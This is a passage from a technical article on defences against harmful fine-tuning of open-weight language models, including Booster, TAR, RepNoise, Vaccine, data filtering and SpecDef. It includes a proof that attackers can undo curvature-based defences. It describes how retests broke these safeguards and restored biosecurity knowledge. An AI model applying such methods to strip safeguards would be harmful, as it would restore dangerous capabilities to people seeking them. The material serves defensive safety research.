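where f is the loss on safe answers, h is the loss on harmful ones, and w′ is what the weights would become after one harmful training step of length s. The bracket is therefore the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. Suppose the step would take the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.5. The penalty is then 0.5λ, and training looks for nearby weights from which the same step would only reach, say, 2.9. Unlike RepNoise, Booster does not try to make the harmful loss high. The defended model in fact started with a fairly low one, which then fell slowly under attack.

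Booster cut the share of harmful answers from 33.7% to 8.3% in a test with 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were short texts to classify by sentiment. When the harmless examples were general instructions instead, the share fell only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Booster needs few harmful examples (50 were enough), but it is sensitive to its settings. Increasing the step length s from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of harmful answers to 72.4%.

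A single simulated step is a poor imitation of a determined attacker, who will take hundreds. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates attacks of 64 steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first give the model an ordinary safeguard and then minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over different attacks. L_TR is low if the safeguard has survived, and L_retain is low if the model has kept its general abilities. The two λs balance these aims. The training uses an inner and an outer loop, as Henderson and colleagues did for self-destructing models, and checks the safeguard at several points along each simulated attack.

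The choice of L_TR was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty than by maximizing the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues had done. They trained the model to spread its predictions over all possible next words on hazardous text, even after an attack. When the attacker's loss was maximized instead, the model learned to make it rise sharply during the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

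The TAR paper tested its method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. On biosecurity, the undefended model answered 70.5% correctly. After 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the best rival method averaged 61.3%. Guessing would give 25%. TAR's initial safeguard in this test pushed activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, rather like the noise term in RepNoise. Without the simulated attacks used in TAR's training, the average was 61.6%, so those attacks were responsible for nearly all of the resistance.

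TAR's resistance seems to depend on simulating the right kind of attack during training. Tamirisa and colleagues found that attackers could break an earlier version by training on harmless material first and then on biosecurity text, which brought accuracy back to 58.7%. Once they included this attack in the simulations, it brought accuracy to only 29.7%. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

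### Who controls the fine-tuning?

The developer applies all four methods before the fine-tuning, but they are designed to stop different kinds of attacker. The times below for RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster come from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which ordinary refusal training took 0.54 hours.

| Defence | Who runs the fine-tuning | What the defence changes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
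| RepNoise | The attacker | Activations on harmful text | 2.69 hours; needs paired harmful and safe answers |
| Vaccine | The service provider | Sensitivity of refusals to shifts in activations | 1.06 hours |
| Booster | The service provider | How much the model learns from a harmful step | 1.86 hours |
| TAR | The attacker | Behaviour after simulated attacks | Eight 80 GB processors; 10.6 points of general accuracy |

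The extra computing is a small, one-time expense for a company that can train a large model. Memory may matter more to smaller developers. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) criticizes the original Vaccine for having to store activations, gradients and disturbances for every layer, and proposes disturbing only some layers. TAR's loss of general accuracy is the most serious drawback in the table, because it would affect every user of the model. Its biosecurity safeguard lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions from 67.3% to 54.7%.

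Rosati and colleagues distinguish RepNoise from Vaccine by saying that Vaccine assumes the defender keeps control of the fine-tuning. This is true of the setting Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for, which is fine-tuning as a service, but the method doesn't require it. Vaccine changes only the refusal training that comes before fine-tuning, so a developer could apply it and then publish the weights. Rosati and colleagues tested it in roughly this way, by attacking a model that had already received the defence.

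Their comparison also included Security Vectors, a defence that does require the provider to control fine-tuning. The provider attaches a small extra module during fine-tuning that makes the model act as though it had already learned the harmful task, so it has little left to learn from training. Someone who had the weights could leave the module out.

Vaccine still has an easier task when a provider controls the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues play down its weaker results on very harmful data, arguing that a provider's screening would probably catch such data. An attacker with open weights faces no such screening. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), likewise describes Vaccine and Booster as designed for platforms to use. It adds that tests of both have mostly used harmful data similar to the data used in the defence.

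These differences make it hard to rank the four methods by their published results. RepNoise did very well in its own paper, but when Huang and colleagues compared it with Booster, it reduced the share of harmful answers only from 33.7% to 32.1%. They trained small add-on adapters instead of all the model's weights, and this difference alone could explain the poor result because RepNoise is so sensitive to its settings.

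Booster succeeded against a mild attack, since only 100 of the 1,000 examples in its main test were harmful. With 2,500 examples, 250 of them harmful, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.3% to 50.9%. An attacker with open weights and the 10,000 harmful examples that RepNoise faced would probably get past Booster easily.

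## Where these defences fail, and the proof of a limit

The published results for RepNoise and TAR held up poorly when other researchers repeated the tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the released RepNoise model with the original code, data and settings. They changed only one thing, shuffling the training examples, and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

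The worst run matters most, because an attacker can train five copies and keep the one that gives harmful answers. The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the RepNoise paper's custom training program with a standard one.

TAR did no better, although Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the biosecurity version. In the TAR paper, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. In Qi and colleagues' five runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, which is close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

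Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason for TAR's apparent strength. The attack's first few training steps changed the weights so much that they probably wrecked the model. When the attack began more gently, training went smoothly and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The TAR paper had reported an average over many attacks, most of which used the same method and data with different settings. That average is a poor measure of how TAR performs against an attacker who picks the best settings.

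Neither defence seems to have removed the information it was meant to. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its biosecurity accuracy after training on text that its developers had selected as safe to keep. Such text shouldn't teach the hazardous facts, so the model probably still contained them. An early version of TAR got more than 45% of the questions right without any training when the testers put them in the usual chat format. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

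Rosati co-authored a broader study that reached similar conclusions, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The study tested eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in the TAR paper. The original model scored 70%. RepNoise lowered this to 29%, but the most effective attack brought it back to 65%. Some of the best methods failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

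TAR's figure rose only from 28% to 36% in this study, but the model it protected could barely write, scoring 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversational answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. TAR therefore came closest to meeting the resistance condition but clearly failed the stability condition.

### Relearning at different learning rates

In February 2026 Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise, TAR and other earlier defences against relearning, in which fine-tuning restores a removed capability. They trained each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. The table shows the average number of steps before accuracy exceeded 60%. For models that never exceeded 60%, it shows the accuracy after 510 steps.

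| Model | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5×10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance (filtered training data) | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached (48%) | 126 |

RepNoise and TAR withstood the attack only at the lowest learning rate, which offers very little protection because attackers choose the rate. At 10⁻⁵, TAR failed after 66 steps, or about 400 questions. RepNoise did somewhat better on the task it was designed for, but the improvement would hardly hinder an attacker. When the attack used BeaverTails examples at 10⁻⁵, the model defended by RepNoise became harmful after 130 steps, compared with 63 for undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

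### Removing the knowledge before training

The Deep Ignorance model did best of the earlier defences. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a different approach by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the total, while a milder one used a classifier to keep some of them in the last stage of training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

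The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology papers. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it did with some defences added after training.

Rosati and colleagues needed only 126 steps to push such a model above 60%, probably in large part because they trained it on questions from the same benchmark as the test, while O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers. Practice questions can teach test-taking tricks as well as biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. The 126-step result is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned much about dangerous biology. The same problem affects the other rows of the table, but it matters less there because those models had learned the biology in their original training.

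O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot, since their attack took about 17 hours on two processors and anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using harmful information supplied in the prompt, and greater resistance to fine-tuning wouldn't either. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding a defence that disrupts activations on harmful text helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to fine-tune it.

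### Why steep curvature slows training

Rosati and colleagues wanted a defence with a mathematical guarantee, so they asked what determines the convergence rate, which is how quickly training reaches a low error. They considered three ways a defender could reduce it.

- **Trap the model** at weights where the loss on harmful text is high and every small change makes it higher. Such traps seem to be rare in deep networks, and finding them is computationally intractable.
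- **Start far away** from any harmful weights. This is difficult because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts had failed.
- **Increase the curvature** of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

They chose curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Training follows the slope at the current weights, so if the slope changes quickly, a long step overshoots the low point and lands higher on the other side. Ordinary gradient descent diverges once the learning rate η exceeds 2/κ, where κ is the largest curvature.

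A model with two weights shows how a defender can exploit this. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a × b, the input is 1, and the output is wrong by a small amount e. With the loss ½e², one training step changes the error to about

e × [1 − η(a² + b²)]

The error shrinks only if η(a² + b²) is below 2, so the largest stable learning rate η is 2/(a² + b²). With a = b = 1, that is 1. Multiplying a by 1,000 and dividing b by 1,000 leaves their product unchanged, so the model gives the same output for every input. But a² + b² rises to about a million, which lowers the largest stable learning rate to about 2×10⁻⁶.

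These two weights could still learn quickly, because a tiny change in b now has a large effect on the output. But a real model has billions of other weights, and training normally uses a single learning rate for all of them. An unaltered weight that could have learned at a rate of 1 would need about 500,000 times as many steps at 2×10⁻⁶. In practice it may not learn at all, since many language models make no progress at rates below 10⁻⁶.

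A cleverer training method helps only partly. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after

√(2κ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) − 1

steps, where θ₀ are the starting weights and θ* the best ones. Raising κ from 2 to a million multiplies this by about 700. However, the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a particular run may be much faster. Only experiments can show whether high curvature really stops an attack on a large model.

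### SpecDef

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, does to a language model roughly what the example did to two weights. The weights in each layer form matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that increasing the largest singular value of a suitable matrix raises a lower bound on κ, by an amount that depends on the neighbouring layers.

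SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. This takes under 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion parameters. Even with α at one billion, scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than one percentage point.

Rosati and colleagues set α to 10,000 and used ordinary training to repeat the relearning attack on a model that had already unlearned the biology. At all five learning rates, the model was already ruined when they first checked it, after ten steps. They count this as a success for the defence because an attacker wants a working model, which seems fair. Three training methods that adapt to curvature also failed once α was high enough, although the same kind of method often defeated the older defences.

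SpecDef needs a large α and enough altered layers to work. On Stable Diffusion, an image generator, it fully prevented fine-tuning from restoring nudity when α was 10,000 and at least 25 layers were altered. With one or five layers, it gave little protection. Too small an α can even speed up harmful training, because steeper slopes produce larger updates that are still stable. When Rosati and colleagues applied a mild version to the RepNoise model, relearning took 26 steps at a learning rate where 510 steps had previously not been enough.

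SpecDef's biggest drawback is that it blocks harmless training too. A hospital that tried to fine-tune the model on medical notes would ruin it just as an attacker would. Rosati's immunization conditions make trainability optional, so this doesn't disqualify SpecDef, but it does remove one of the main reasons for publishing weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might tie the high curvature to particular kinds of data.

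### The limit theorem

SpecDef does not hide its changes, so an attacker who knows about them might reverse them. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit, which would apply even if the changes were better hidden. The proof has two parts.

The first part shows that a defender can raise κ without limit, while leaving the model's outputs the same, only by changing the weight matrices. It assumes that the layers run in sequence, the inputs have a maximum size, and the components between the matrices neither amplify signals much nor respond too abruptly. Rosati and colleagues argue that standard language models satisfy similar conditions under mild further assumptions.

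The second part gives the attacker's cost. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the model's n weight matrices. An attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, which makes the model roughly k times as large. Suppose M is one million. Doubling the size of the model brings it down to 1,000, tripling it brings it down to 100, and a sixfold increase brings it down to 10. If the defender responds by raising M to one trillion, the attacker needs a twelvefold increase to get back to 10. The defender has made M a million times larger, and the attacker's model has only doubled in size.

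Rosati and colleagues tested this on a model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers, which made the model about twice as large. Restoring fast training required a model about 4 times the size of the defended one when α was 100,000, 6 times at one million and 10 times at ten million. When α was ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

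The extra memory is a minor burden with a small model. With a very large one, it could put the attack beyond a hobbyist's means, but it would not stop the attackers with million-dollar budgets whom Rosati's critic on the forum had in mind.

### Safety without adversaries, security against them

Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. They use "safety" for settings without an adversary, such as a company accidentally weakening a model's safety guards while fine-tuning it, or a training process that happens to reward bad behaviour. Security concerns people who are trying to defeat the defence. Qi and colleagues had made much the same distinction between average-case safety and worst-case security. They compared a good security claim to the rating of a safe that can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

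The theorem rules out security guarantees from this kind of defence but not its use for safety, since nobody makes a model ten times larger by accident. However, SpecDef currently prevents accidents by preventing all fine-tuning. A company that needs a customized model would have to choose another one or learn to undo the defence.

For security, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to more traditional tools:

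- **Hardware attestation**, in which a chip proves what software it is running, so that a model could be restricted to approved set-ups.
- **Functional encryption**, which lets someone compute a particular result from encrypted data without seeing the rest.
- **Model compilation**, which might turn a model into a program that people can run but not easily retrain.

They name these as research directions but don't offer designs. Each would probably work by stopping users from freely reading or changing the weights. A model protected this way might still be free to download, but it would no longer be fully open-weight.

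### How far does the theorem reach?

Rosati and colleagues sometimes describe the result more broadly than the proof allows. In the main text they write that any method that maximizes the time needed for harmful training is vulnerable to this attack, but the theorem covers only defences that work by raising curvature. The case against traps and distant starting points comes from earlier research and failed attempts, which give good reasons to doubt these defences but don't prove that they must fail.

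RepNoise and TAR seem to fall outside the theorem as well. Rosati and colleagues examined these and other older defences and found singular values much like those of the undefended model. They suspect that such methods make the loss unusually flat for harmful examples, so that training has only small gradients to follow. They write in an appendix that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". The evidence against RepNoise and TAR comes from the retests, which are strong enough without the theorem.

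The theorem does not cover removing dangerous training data either. It concerns changes that make a model harder to train but leave its outputs unchanged, whereas filtering changes what the model learns. A filtered model has no inflated singular values for the attacker to reduce, and making the model larger would not supply the missing facts. Filtering also weakens the argument that a pretrained model always starts close to harmful weights, because that argument assumes the model has already learned most of what it needs.

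Filtering still isn't secure, because an attacker with enough good data could probably teach the model what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues think it likely that other attacks would work better than the ones they tried. Their experiments covered only one field. They suspect that filtering worked there because the facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be toxic without such knowledge.
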